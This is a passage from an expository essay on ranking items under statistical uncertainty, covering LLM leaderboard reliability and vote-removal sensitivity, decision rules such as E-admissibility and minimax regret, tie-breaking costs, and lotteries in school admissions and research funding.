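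A single run would have been less reliable. On GSM8K, 9 of the 20 runs ranked the models differently from the 20-run average, and all the changes were among three closely matched models.

### Independence between questions

After two runs, the same method had ordered 41 of the 45 pairs on GSM8K. This result assumes that random variation in a model's answer to one question is independent of the variation in its other answers during the same run. The assumption could fail if, for example, the answers share a cache or a source of random numbers. A test found no significant dependence, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

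Without the assumption, each run of 1,319 questions counts as one observation. After 100 such runs, the method had ordered only the 24 pairs with gaps of more than 14 percentage points.

The drop from 41 to 24 comes more from how the method measures evidence than from real doubt about the models. Like the methods based on imaginary gamblers, it multiplies a sum of money after each observation. When each observation is a whole run, a gap of 14 points can multiply the money by at most about 1.07, however consistent the results are. A hundred runs can multiply it by at most about 1,100, which is roughly what the method requires when there are 90 possible claims.

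An ordinary t-test on the 100 run averages would not require independence between questions either. Judging by the published spread between runs, Granite-4.1-8B's lead over Phi-4 would be about nine standard errors, although it is only 0.7 points. But the t-test relies on a normal approximation and is valid for only one planned look at the data. The number of supported comparisons therefore depends on which guarantee the analyst wants, as well as on the assumptions made about the questions.

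### Removing a few votes

Some leaderboards rank models from people's votes, and a few of those votes can decide which model comes first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two Bradley-Terry scores, removes the most influential votes, and fits the model again. The second fit confirms that the order changes, but the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change it.

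| Data | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes came from an early data set, and both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing these votes moved the model from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets like these have a large effect because a vote's pull on a Bradley-Terry score is roughly the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the predicted chance of winning. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a win has an upward pull of 0.05 and a loss has a downward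 pull of 0.95, so one loss cancels 19 wins.

This sensitivity is different from sampling error, which is the variation we would see if another random group of people voted. Vote removal searches the existing votes for the few that matter most, and random variation would rarely pick out those votes together. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 each time, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In all the other data sets, it stayed the same in every trial.

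The 77% figure also shows how small the lead was. Removing a random 1% of the votes typically shifts an estimate by only about a tenth of its standard error. For the lead to change sign in 23 of 100 trials, it must have been around 0.07 standard errors. A significance test would have left this pair unresolved, so it is not very surprising that two votes could reverse it.

A comparison can also be statistically significant and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose two models meet n times and the winner's lead has a z-score of z. The winner then has z√n more votes than the loser, and removing that many of its wins makes the result even. As a share of all the votes, this is

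z√n / n = z / √n

With a z-score of 3, this is 300 votes out of 10,000 (3%) but 3,000 out of a million (0.3%), even though the statistical evidence is equally strong. Percentages from data sets of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but its smaller size alone would make the percentage about four times as high as Chatbot Arena's at the same z-score. Huang and colleagues also find that larger gaps between scores make a ranking harder to change.

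Huang and colleagues repeated the check on rankings that allow for sampling error by letting models share first place. Removing 29 Chatbot Arena votes, or 0.05%, added another model to the top group. On WebDev Arena, which compares models at building websites, removing 160 votes, or 1.5%, left the leader sharing first place. These removals took away the support for a comparison without reversing it, which can happen to any comparison that only just passes a threshold.

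The check is most useful when votes may not be independent, such as when one person casts many votes or someone tries to rig the result. Ordinary confidence intervals usually assume independence. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could change the top rankings.

### Orders that reverse between tasks and users

More runs and more votes make an average more precise, but they do not make the order the same for every task. The ten models tested on four benchmarks include some clear reversals. Four of them scored as follows:

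| Model | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.4% | 84.9% |
| Phi-4 | 62.7% | 90.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 61.2% | 91.4% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 54.9% | 47.7% |

The top three models are in opposite orders on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, and *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards* found enough evidence to order every pair of them on each benchmark. Falcon-H1R-7B is fourth on MMLU-Pro and last on GSM8K. The data order 42 pairs on both benchmarks, and 10 of those pairs have opposite orders. More runs could not remove these disagreements, because each order is correct for its own benchmark's questions.

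A combined ranking then depends on how much each benchmark counts. If every question counts equally, the order is Qwen3.5-9B, Phi-4, Granite-4.1-8B. Qwen3.5-9B comes first because MMLU-Pro has about nine times as many questions as the other benchmark. If the two benchmarks count equally, the order is Phi-4, Granite-4.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B. Enough runs would establish either ranking precisely, but not which weighting is right.

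Differences between subjects can have a similar effect within one benchmark. The models that Kotawala found in fourth and fifth place on MMLU-Pro are 6.6 points apart. If the questions are independent, 432 of them are enough to detect this gap. But the gap comes mostly from a few of the benchmark's 14 subjects, so further questions from the same subject partly repeat the same evidence. To allow for this, Kotawala multiplies the number of questions needed by

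1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the average number of questions per subject, about 859, and c measures how alike the gaps are within a subject. For this pair c is only 0.036, but the multiplier is more than 31, and the number of questions needed rises to 13,621. That is more than MMLU-Pro has.

With this correction, six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models are below the benchmark's resolution, up from four. If the questions are grouped by difficulty instead of subject, all nine are below it. The correction makes sense for someone who wants to know how the models would do on other subjects, but it is unnecessary for someone who cares only about these 14 subjects in these proportions.

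A global ranking can go wrong for groups of users in the same way. Suppose a leaderboard has 90,000 votes on English prompts and 10,000 on prompts in another language. Model A wins 53% of the English votes against model B but only 40% of the others. Overall, A wins 51.7%, which is almost 11 standard errors above an even split. In the other language, B is ahead by 20 standard errors, so the global ranking is wrong for that group. If the group cast more than about 23% of the votes, the global order would reverse, even if nobody's preferences changed.

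Menendez and colleagues' prompt-dependent rankings can handle this case by placing A first for English prompts and B first for the others. A confidence diagram would leave the pair unresolved, which is accurate for all prompts taken together but unhelpful to someone who writes in only one language. The order may also depend on taste. Huang and colleagues note that common topics on Chatbot Arena include poetry and film recommendations, where people can reasonably disagree about which answer is better.

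### Where order is easiest to find

The size of the gaps matters most. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as much data. Adding items raises the threshold only slowly, but does more harm by shrinking the gaps between neighbours on the scale.

This helps explain why the ends of a ranking are often clearer than the middle. Scores tend to bunch in the middle and spread out at the ends. In the PISA results, the gap between Chile and Mexico is 32 points, while the top five countries are all within 9 points. Some of the pattern is also arithmetic. If every item could be up to six places from its estimated position, the first item would have a rank interval of 7 places and an item in the middle would have one of 13.

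The top two places on an AI leaderboard are often unresolved, as they are on MT-Bench and ACEBench and were in Chatbot Arena's early votes. When *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards* compared five commercial models on ACEBench, the top two were again unresolved, but MiniMax-M3 was clearly last. The leading models may be close together because developers copy each other's methods and compete for the same scores. The weaker models in these comparisons are more varied, and some are much older.

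MMLU-Pro is an exception in the opposite direction, since 20 runs of 12,032 questions were enough to order even the middle of the list. The data on hospital deaths and on the effects of moving to a new area barely determine even the top and bottom of the rankings.

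## Choosing among undominated items

Someone who wants the best item can use a partial order to narrow the choice, discarding every item that another one dominates. If the only supported comparison among A, B and C is "A above C", this rules out C and leaves A and B.

Discarding dominated options can settle one part of a decision but not another. Han estimated a partial order of eight plans for diplomas and job training from data on 9,223 disadvantaged Americans. A plan counted as better if it gave more people above-median earnings over 30 months. Two plans were undominated. Both would train only people whose earlier earnings were below the 80th percentile, but only one would give everyone a diploma. The data therefore favoured a training policy but did not show whether to give everyone a diploma. When Han also counted earlier earnings, only the plan with diplomas for everyone remained. It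 beat the most expensive plan, which gives everyone both a diploma and training. Han describes the conclusion about training as certain, but the estimates ignore sampling noise.

### Maximal and optimal choices

An option is *maximal* if no available option is better, and *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal. With two options, both are optimal if they are equal, but if neither is at least as good as the other, both are maximal and neither is optimal. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that people often hold out for an optimal choice when reason requires only a maximal one.

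When the comparisons come from data, an item is maximal if no other item is shown to be above it, and optimal if it is shown to be at least as good as all the others. A and B are both maximal, but the tests do not show that either is optimal. A finite partial order always has a maximal item, but it may not have an optimal one. There is always a maximal item because repeatedly moving from an item to one above it never leads back to an earlier item, so the process must eventually stop.

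Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. He illustrates the danger of insisting on an optimal choice with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks. On Sen's reading, one stack was probably better, but the ass could not tell which. It should still have eaten from either.

The same reasoning applies when no further facts would help. Sen imagines a man who can prevent either the destruction of the historic city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or the killing of a thousand people elsewhere. After reflecting as much as he can, the man may still be unable to rank the two. Sen thinks the man can then reasonably prevent either one, but cannot determine which by reasoning alone. Decision theorists have nonetheless proposed several rules for choosing among undominated options, which often select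 different options.

### Any undominated option

The most permissive rule is to take any undominated option. It adds no assumptions to the evidence, but a series of choices that it allows can leave someone with an option worse than the one they started with. Suppose someone who owns A swaps it for B, because the data do not rank A above B. Later they swap B for C, because the data do not rank B above C either. They now own C, although the data showed from the start that A is better. To avoid this, they have to remember what they have given up and refuse anything worse.

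The rule can also permit an option that is never the best, such as Y in the earlier example. In that example, X is worth q, Y is worth 0.4 and Z is worth 1 − q, where q could be anything from 0 to 1. We can think of X as a bet that pays 1 if some event happens, Z as a bet that pays 1 if it does not, and Y as a certain 0.4.

### Options that could be best

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule. It starts from a *credal set*, which *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) describes as the set of probability distributions that fit what the chooser knows. An option is *E-admissible* (the E stands for "expectation") if at least one distribution in the set gives it an expected value at least as high as every rival's.

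According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), an undominated option may rely on a different distribution for each rival, whereas an E-admissible option needs a single distribution that works against them all. Y can beat X under one distribution and Z under another, but it can't beat both under the same one, so Y is not E-admissible, while X and Z are.

One argument for Levi's rule uses lotteries. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives an example in which a lottery over two decisions is preferable to a third, undominated decision, and suggests that the third should perhaps not count as a good choice. The same is true of Y. A coin toss between X and Z has an expected value of

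½q + ½(1 − q) = 0.5

whatever q is, so it always beats Y by 0.1.

The two rules usually agree once lotteries count as options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss a theorem by Peter Walley in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, which is also the source of the example with X, Y and Z. Under this theorem, the undominated options are exactly the E-admissible ones if every lottery over the options is available and the credal set includes its boundary. They also construct a case with part of the boundary missing, in which an undominated option is never best even though lotteries are allowed.

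The main objection to Levi's rule is that it rejects safe compromises. A cautious person might want the 0.4 that Y guarantees. Levi considers security only when choosing among E-admissible options, and Y is not one of them. A defender could reply that if the values already reflect how much the chooser needs the money, the chooser loses nothing that matters by rejecting Y. The cautious person may still dislike relying on a probability that nobody knows.

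Levi's rule also takes more work to apply, because it requires comparing each option with all its rivals at once. *Finite approximations to coherent choice* (2012) treats the undominated set as an approximation that keeps only pairwise preferences. A compromise is to allow undominated options that come close enough to being E-admissible, and *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* proposes such a rule. Y comes closest to being best when q is 0.5, where it falls 0.1 short, so whether to allow it depends on whether a shortfall of 0.1 matters.

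### A prior, the worst case or the largest regret

Someone willing to put a single probability distribution on q can choose the option with the highest expected value. If q is 0.6 on average, X is worth 0.6 and Y and Z are each worth 0.4, so they would choose X. This rule ranks all the options and never picks Y, because either X or Z is always worth at least 0.5. But the choice can depend entirely on the prior. Two people whose averages for q are 0.49 and 0.51 would choose Z and X respectively, even though nothing in the data favours either average.

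Manski discusses two rules for people who do not find any such prior credible. The *maximin* rule chooses the option with the best worst case. The *minimax-regret* rule looks at how far each option could fall short of the best one available:

regret of an option = value of the best option − value of this option

It calculates this for every possible value of q, takes the largest figure for each option, and chooses the option whose largest figure is smallest.

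| Option | Value | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | q | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Z | 1 − q | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss between X and Z | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.5 |

X has its largest regret, 1, when q is 0, because Z is then worth 1 and X is worth 0. Z has the same regret when q is 1. Y has its largest regret, 0.6, when q is 0 or 1, because the best option is then worth 1 and Y is worth 0.4. If the coin toss is not available, maximin and minimax regret both select Y, even though Y is not the best option at any value of q.

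Maximin and minimax regret can both choose an item that cannot be best, because neither rule is designed to find the best item. Maximin maximizes the guaranteed outcome, and minimax regret limits how far the choice can fall short of the best. Y is a reasonable choice for either purpose. Someone who wants a chance of holding the best item should also check whether the chosen item could be best.

Maximin compares options only by their worst cases. If X and Y were the only options and Y were worth 0.01, maximin would still choose Y, giving up a possible gain of 0.99 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01. Minimax regret would choose X. But if Z were also available, minimax regret would choose Y, even if Y were worth only 0.01, because Y's largest regret would be 0.99 and the others' would be 1.

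The regret rule's choice between two options can therefore depend on a third that it does not choose. With Y back at 0.4 and only X and Y available, the largest regret is 0.4 for X and 0.6 for Y, so the rule picks X. Adding Z raises X's largest regret to 1 and leaves Y's at 0.6, so the rule switches to Y. Regret is about missed opportunities, and a new option creates new ones, but it would still be awkward for a hiring committee to prefer one candidate to another only because a third had applied.

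If the coin toss is available, both rules choose it. It guarantees only an average, since after the toss the chooser holds either X or Z and could end up with nothing. For maximin, choosing the toss also violates *independence*, a principle of expected utility theory, because the rule ranks Y above both X and Z but ranks a mixture of X and Z above Y.

### Splitting instead of choosing

Someone choosing for many people can sometimes split the group instead of tossing a coin. If half of a large group gets X and half gets Z, the group's average is 0.5 for certain, whatever q is.

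Manski works out the split that minimises the largest regret for two treatments. Let L and U be the lowest and highest possible success rates of each treatment, and suppose that any combination of rates within those limits is possible. The share of people who should get treatment B is

(U_B − L_A) / ((U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B))

In the earlier example with patients, the recovery rate was between 40% and 90% for A and between 25% and 75% for B. If everyone has to get the same treatment, A's largest regret is 75 − 40 = 35 points and B's is 90 − 25 = 65 points, so the rule chooses A. If patients can be split between the treatments, the formula assigns B to 35% of them and A to the rest. The largest regret is then about 23 points whichever treatment is better. Maximin would still assign A to everyone, since A's worst case is 40% and B's is 25%.

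If the planner splits patients between the treatments, some will certainly get the worse one. But if the planner assigns the treatments at random, the results will show which is better, and everyone can then switch to it.

### Choosing from noisy results

When the uncertainty comes from sampling noise, the estimates contain information that the partial order leaves out. For example, if A won 56 of 100 comparisons with B, the data do not establish that A is better, but someone who has to pick one and has no other reason to prefer either should pick A.

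Manski criticises the common practice of keeping an established treatment unless a test shows that a new one is better. Such tests fix the chance of one kind of error, usually at 5%, and ignore how much each kind of error would cost. With noisy data, the regret of a decision rule is instead

chance of choosing the worse item × how much worse it is

Suppose B is already in use, and consider two rules for deciding whether to replace it with A after 100 comparisons. The cautious rule switches only if A wins at least 62, the number needed to pass the threshold of 2.39. If A's true chance of winning is 59%, which is 9 percentage points above even, this rule keeps B about 69% of the time, for an expected loss of about 6 points (69% of 9). The simple rule picks whichever item won more. If A's true chance is 54%, it picks B about 21% of the time, for an expected loss of about 0.8 points (21% of 4).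 These are close to the worst cases for the two rules, so the cautious rule's largest expected loss is about seven times as high.

The cautious rule may still make sense if switching is expensive or if A has risks that the comparisons don't measure. But a threshold that limits false claims in a published order is not necessarily a good one for deciding whether to switch.

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2023) extends a 2012 result by Jörg Stoye and derives a rule for choosing between two policies under both sampling noise and partial identification. The rule minimises the largest possible regret when the noise is normally distributed and its size is known. If the range of effects that an unlimited sample would leave open is small compared with the noise, the rule picks one policy outright. Otherwise it sometimes picks at random. One interpretation is that noisy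 data already make the choice vary from sample to sample, which hedges against a large mistake, whereas with precise data only deliberate randomisation can provide that hedge.

Yata applied the method to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso, which used a score to choose 132 of 293 villages to receive schools. The data provide little information about villages far below the cut-off, so the method needs an assumption about how quickly enrolment can change with the score. Across a plausible range of such assumptions, the resulting decision was not to build schools in the highest-scoring fifth of the villages not chosen, because the benefit would not justify the cost.

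### Choosing the top few

Often the task is to choose several items, such as finalists for a prize. With n items and k places, the supported comparisons determine each item's status:

- It is certainly in if at least n − k items are shown to be below it.
- It is certainly out if at least k items are shown to be above it.
- Otherwise it is undetermined.

For the five commuting zones, the results are:

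| Places | Certainly in | Certainly out | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Linton | Albany | Gordon, Trenton, Jordan |
| 3 | Linton | Albany | Gordon, Trenton, Jordan |
| 4 | Linton, Gordon, Trenton | None | Jordan, Albany |

"Certainly" here has the same 95% guarantee as the rank intervals. If there are two places to fill, the data determine one, and the chooser needs a decision rule to pick among three candidates for the other.

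Some combinations of undetermined items may be ruled out. In the two leagues where A is above B and C is above D, all four items are undetermined if there are two places. But choosing B without A, or D without C, would leave out an item that the data show to be better than one chosen. That leaves three of the six possible pairs: A and B, A and C, and C and D.

Han suggests another way to fill the places. The undominated items form the set of best items. After these are removed, the items that are now undominated form the second-best set, and so on. This method is convenient, but its results are easy to misread. With the original A, B and C, the first set contains A and B and the second contains only C, so someone choosing two items would take A and B, although the direct tests do not put B above C.

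### When someone must pick one

Someone who has to pick a single item often can't do so from the partial order alone. The order also lacks information that most of the rules need, since regret depends on the size of the differences and E-admissibility on how the unresolved comparisons are connected. An analyst should therefore publish the estimates alongside the diagram.

The order does, however, show which part of a choice comes from evidence. A person who picks A can say that the data rule out C and that the choice of A over B follows the higher estimate, so someone who disagrees knows what to dispute. Han recommends a similar check for a policy chosen using strong assumptions, which is to see whether it is dominated in a partial order built from weaker ones. If it is, the stronger assumptions conflict with what the data show under the weaker ones. If it isn't, the choice among the undominated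 policies may depend on the stronger assumptions.

A long list of undominated items is also informative. When the data eliminate no items, Han treats the lack of a recommendation as a sign that the policymaker needs better data.

### Which comparison to buy next

More comparisons are worth running only if they could change the choice. To find the best of A, B and C, the next comparison should be between A and B. C is already out of contention because it ranks below A, so comparing A and C again would not help. Showing that B is above C would leave A and B unresolved. Comparing B and C further could settle first place only by showing that C is above B, which would put A above both, but B has won 60 of their 100 contests so far.

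If A's true chance of beating B is 56%, resolving the pair would probably take about 600 more comparisons, and the analyst would need a method that accounts for testing the results a second time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, contests with C provide some indirect evidence about the gap between A and B, but each adds less than a quarter as much information as a direct contest. Direct contests are therefore the better choice unless they cost more than four times as much.

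Which pair to compare next can depend on the aim. If there are two places to fill, A already has one and either B or C will get the other, so the next comparison should be between B and C. If B's true chance of beating C is 60%, about 250 comparisons in total would probably be enough to decide between them.

With X, Y and Z, the useful comparison is between X and Z, because the better of the two is the best of the three. Comparing X with Y could leave the choice open, because even if X is better than Y, Z might be better than X.

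The chooser can also stop and take A. With equal prior weight on every possible lead, the direct comparisons give A about an 88% chance of being better than B. Knowing for certain which is better would raise the chosen item's chance of winning by only about 0.3 percentage points on average, because if B is better, it is probably only slightly better. That gain would hardly justify 600 more comparisons for a single low-stakes choice, but it might if millions of people were going to use the chosen item.

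## Arbitrary tie-breaking and its costs

If A wins 56 of its 100 comparisons with B and the pair is still unresolved, a chooser can take A because it won more often. The chooser could also take the first item alphabetically, toss a coin, keep the item already in use, or pick the cheaper one. People call all of these methods tie-breakers, even when the pair is unresolved rather than tied, but they differ in what they add to the evidence.

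| Tie-breaker | Choice between A and B | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | A, which won more comparisons | Information that the test's threshold leaves out |
| Alphabetical or list order | A, because of its name | Nothing |
| Random draw | Either, with equal chances | Nothing about merit, but a judgement that equal chances are fair |
| Incumbency | Whichever is in use | A judgement about the cost of change |
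| Secondary criterion | The cheaper one, for example | Information if it predicts the quality being ranked, otherwise a value judgement |

Choosing by the estimate and choosing alphabetically both give A here, so the choice alone doesn't show which rule was used. If B had won 56 times, only the alphabetical rule would still have given A.

If B is in use, keeping it makes sense when A's likely advantage is too small to justify switching, or when B's record contains information that the comparisons lack, such as years without a fault. If neither reason applies, choosing B because it is already in use is as arbitrary as ranking the items by age.

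Secondary criteria can be evidence of quality or separate reasons for choosing an option. A funder that hasn't resolved which of two proposals is better could look at the applicants' earlier results, which may help predict which project will go better. It could also favour a region that has received few grants. That may be a good reason to fund a proposal, but it isn't evidence that the proposal is better, so it shouldn't affect a ranking of quality.

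### Choosing A without claiming that A is better

With equal prior weight on every possible lead, A has about an 88% chance of being the better item. The alternatives do much worse:

| Choice | Chance of having the better item | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 0.3 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 3.2 |
| B | 12% | 6.2 |

The shortfall is how far the chosen item's chance of beating the other falls below 50%, counted as zero when the chosen item is better and averaged over all possible leads.

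A is the better choice under any prior that treats the two items alike, although the 88% probability that A is better changes with the prior. For example, someone who expects most pairs to be closely matched might use a bell-shaped prior centred on an even contest, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The probability then falls to about 67%. Reversing the choice would require other evidence in B's favour.

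Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a chooser has a full probability model of the data, some fixed choice has an expected value at least as high as any lottery's. This is because a lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of its options, and an average can't exceed the highest of them.

None of this justifies publishing "A above B" as a finding. Imagine 100 separate pairs, each with the same evidence as A and B. Someone who picks the leader every time will be correct in about 88 cases, and no other rule based on these results would do better. But a table that presents all 100 leads as established will contain about 12 false claims. Someone who must choose has to accept those errors, but a table can list the pairs as unresolved.

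### When later users take the order literally

People who cite a published rank usually leave out the reason for it. Suppose ten tables all fail to separate A from B, and each lists unresolved items alphabetically. A will appear above B in all ten, which looks like strong evidence that A ranks higher, even though the order is due entirely to alphabetical sorting.

A fixed order also favours the same party every time. If two suppliers tie in 20 tenders and the buyer breaks ties alphabetically, one supplier gets all 20 contracts. With a coin toss each time, the chance that either supplier gets all 20 is about one in 524,000. Over several years, an alphabetical rule can decide which business survives, even though a single use does little harm.

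Even a small effect of name order could decide a close race if it always helped the same candidate. Varying the order between precincts, as Ohio did in its judicial races, spreads the advantage among the candidates.

### Lottery numbers in school admissions

School admissions show what happens when an arbitrary order is used as if it were real in a later step. New York City assigns students to public high schools using deferred acceptance. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no school rejects anyone.

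Many schools give large groups of students the same priority, so the city uses random numbers to order them. These are real ties, because the schools' rules treat the students as equal. In an unresolved pair, one student might be ahead, but nobody can tell.

The procedure then treats the random order as part of the school's rules. A matching is *stable* if no student prefers another school that either has a free place or gave one to someone with lower priority. Random numbers add priorities that the schools never set, which rules out some assignments that would otherwise be stable. Erdil and Ergin (2008), in *What's the Matter with Tie-Breaking?*, call these restrictions "artificial stability constraints" and say they make students worse off.

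*Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth, 2009) gives an example of how arbitrary tie-breaking can do harm. The names used here are added. Three schools have one place each.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | South | North | West |
| Lee | North | South | West |
| Max | North | South | West |

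North gives all three students equal priority. South puts Lee first, then Kim, then Max. West puts Max first. A lottery at North produces the order Kim, Max, Lee.

1. Kim applies to South, and Lee and Max apply to North. North keeps Max because of the lottery.
2. Lee applies to South, which takes Lee and rejects Kim.
3. Kim applies to North, which takes Kim and rejects Max.
4. Max applies to South, which keeps Lee, and then gets a place at West.

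Kim is now at North and Lee is at South, so each has the other's first choice. If they swapped, both would gain and Max would still be at West. North has no preference between Lee and Max, but the lottery put Max ahead of Lee there. The procedure therefore rules out the swap, because Lee would appear to be taking a place that belongs to Max.

Abdulkadiroğlu and his co-authors, who had helped design the New York system, measured the loss from tie-breaking by running the assignment with 250 different random draws, using the choices of students applying in 2006–2007. On average, about 1,500 students (1.9%) could have moved to a school they preferred without harming any other student or breaking a real priority. Every draw left some students in this position. If the city had also been willing to override real priorities, about 4,300 more students (5.5%) could have gained, again without moving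 anyone to a school they liked less. The priorities themselves cause that second loss, so only the 1.9% is due to tie-breaking. In Boston, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found negligible losses of both kinds.

The kind of draw also mattered. When each student had one random number for all schools, an average of 32,105 students got their first choice, compared with 29,850 when each student had a separate number at every school. But the single number left about 190 more students without a place. City officials first thought separate numbers were fairer, and the fact that a student with a bad single number has it at every school helps explain why.

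Erdil and Ergin provide an efficient algorithm that finds the harmless swaps, but if a city ran it after the lottery, students could gain by lying. Suppose Kim's true order is South, West, North. If Kim reports this honestly, Kim goes to West, Lee to South and Max to North, and no harmless swap exists. If Kim falsely lists North second, the procedure assigns the places as in the example, and the swap then gives Kim a place at South. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that, whatever tie-breaking rule a city uses, no procedure can improve on deferred acceptance for some students, harm none, and still make honesty every student's best policy. The city may therefore reasonably accept the 1.9% as a loss from arbitrary tie-breaking.

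### Small changes near a cut-off

Sorting by estimates uses the available information, but it can let a tiny difference decide a large outcome. If A leads B by 51 wins to 49 and only one can receive a prize, reversing two judgements gives the prize to B.

Grant decisions often depend on who reviews the application. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2011 study in which Graves and co-authors resampled the scores behind 2,705 Australian grant applications. Of the 620 that won funding, 59% would have lost it under some draws of reviewers. Some of these would rarely have lost, so the typical winner was safer than the 59% suggests. Only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have won under every draw.

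More reviewers would help, though perhaps not enough. Kaplan and co-authors concluded in 2008 that reliably detecting small differences between average scores could take 100 or more reviewers per proposal.

If two proposals have nearly equal estimates, the funder expects to lose almost nothing by picking the wrong one, but one applicant gets a whole grant and the other gets nothing. The funder maximizes expected value by picking the proposal with the higher estimate, but that doesn't explain to an applicant why a difference of a hundredth of a point should decide who gets the grant.

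### Swaps that end with a worse item

A tie-breaker can also do harm over a series of choices. Someone might swap A for B, and then B for C, because each pair is unresolved. The data support "A above C", so they might then reasonably pay a small fee to swap C for A. They would have A again but less money, and could lose more if the same offers were repeated.

Whether this happens depends on the tie-breaker:

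- Point estimates prevent it when the items have scores on one scale, because every swap goes to an item with a higher score.
- Incumbency also prevents it, because the owner changes only when the data show that the new item is better. But an owner who starts with C, and is only ever offered B, never moves.
- A fresh coin toss at every offer gives the owner of A a one-in-four chance of ending with C, if the offers come in the order B, C.
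- Alphabetical order may or may not prevent it, depending on the names. If A, B and C were called Zinc, Nickel and Copper, the owner of Zinc would swap it for Nickel and then for Copper.

A chooser who remembers past options, and refuses anything worse than one of them, avoids the problem under any tie-breaker. But this rule makes choices depend on history. Suppose two people own B and have identical evidence. The one who used to own A must refuse C, while the one who started with B may accept it. It seems odd that having owned A should matter to a choice between B and C. A defender of the rule can answer that the evidence allows either choice, so neither person makes a mistake, and that the rule only stops the former owner of A from making two trades that are each permitted but together replace A with something worse.

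A more practical difficulty is that organisations lose track of what they previously chose. The committee that replaced A with B may have dissolved before C is considered. Its successors can see in a published partial order that A ranks above C, but they need a record of past decisions to know that the organisation once had A.

### Drawing lots for research grants

Some research funders now openly draw lots to break ties. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the main public funder of research in Switzerland, tried this in a fellowship scheme from 2018 to 2020 and has allowed it in all its schemes since 2021. The SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* explains the procedure. Staff write each application's number on a slip of paper and put each slip in an opaque capsule. Someone then draws the capsules from a clear bowl on camera. The SNSF tells each applicant by letter whether a draw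 decided the result, so that applicants don't mistake the outcome of a draw for a judgement of merit.

Few funding decisions are made by drawing lots. In March 2021, drawing lots affected 9 of 278 proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. The SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised* keeps the option for cases where the funding line falls within a group of proposals of the same quality.

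To find that group, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, propose a Bayesian method. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, the proposal's quality, the assessor's tendency to be strict or generous, and random error. From the fitted model, it calculates each proposal's expected rank:

expected rank of i = 1 + sum over the other proposals k of P(k is at least as good as i)

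The funder sets a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. Each proposal has a 50% credible interval, a range that contains its rank with 50% probability. The funder accepts proposals whose intervals lie wholly on the better side of the line and rejects those wholly on the worse side. Proposals whose intervals include the line enter a draw for the remaining money.

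The width of the interval largely determines who enters the draw. Suppose A and B compete for one award and A has an 88% chance of being better. A's expected rank is 1.12, which is also the funding line, and B's is 1.88. A's 50% interval contains only first place and B's contains only second, so A gets the award without a draw. With 95% intervals, both would include first and second place, so A and B would enter a draw and A's chance of the award would drop to 50%. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level a political choice, made to keep the groups small because lotteries are controversial.

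They tried the method on two sets of past applications. In the first, three of the five fellowship panels needed no lottery, and the other two each had to draw lots among four proposals for two fellowships. The second set had 353 project proposals and enough money to fund 106. Based on the percentages Goldberg and his co-authors report, the method would fund 99 outright and draw lots among 13 for the last seven grants.

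In a simulation with known true ranks, the Bayesian ranking had a mean squared error of about 3.7, compared with 4.3 for simple averages. This moderate improvement comes from the statistical model, so it is not evidence that drawing lots leads to better decisions.

### Are the proposals in the draw equal?

Matthias Egger, president of the SNSF's research council when it extended the scheme, defended drawing lots as the fairest solution for projects that are "equally good from a scientific point of view". Drawing lots loses nothing if the projects really are equal. But a rank interval that includes the funding line shows only that the funder is unsure which side of the line a proposal belongs on. Drawing lots among such proposals discards whatever information the estimates contain, as a coin toss between A and B would.

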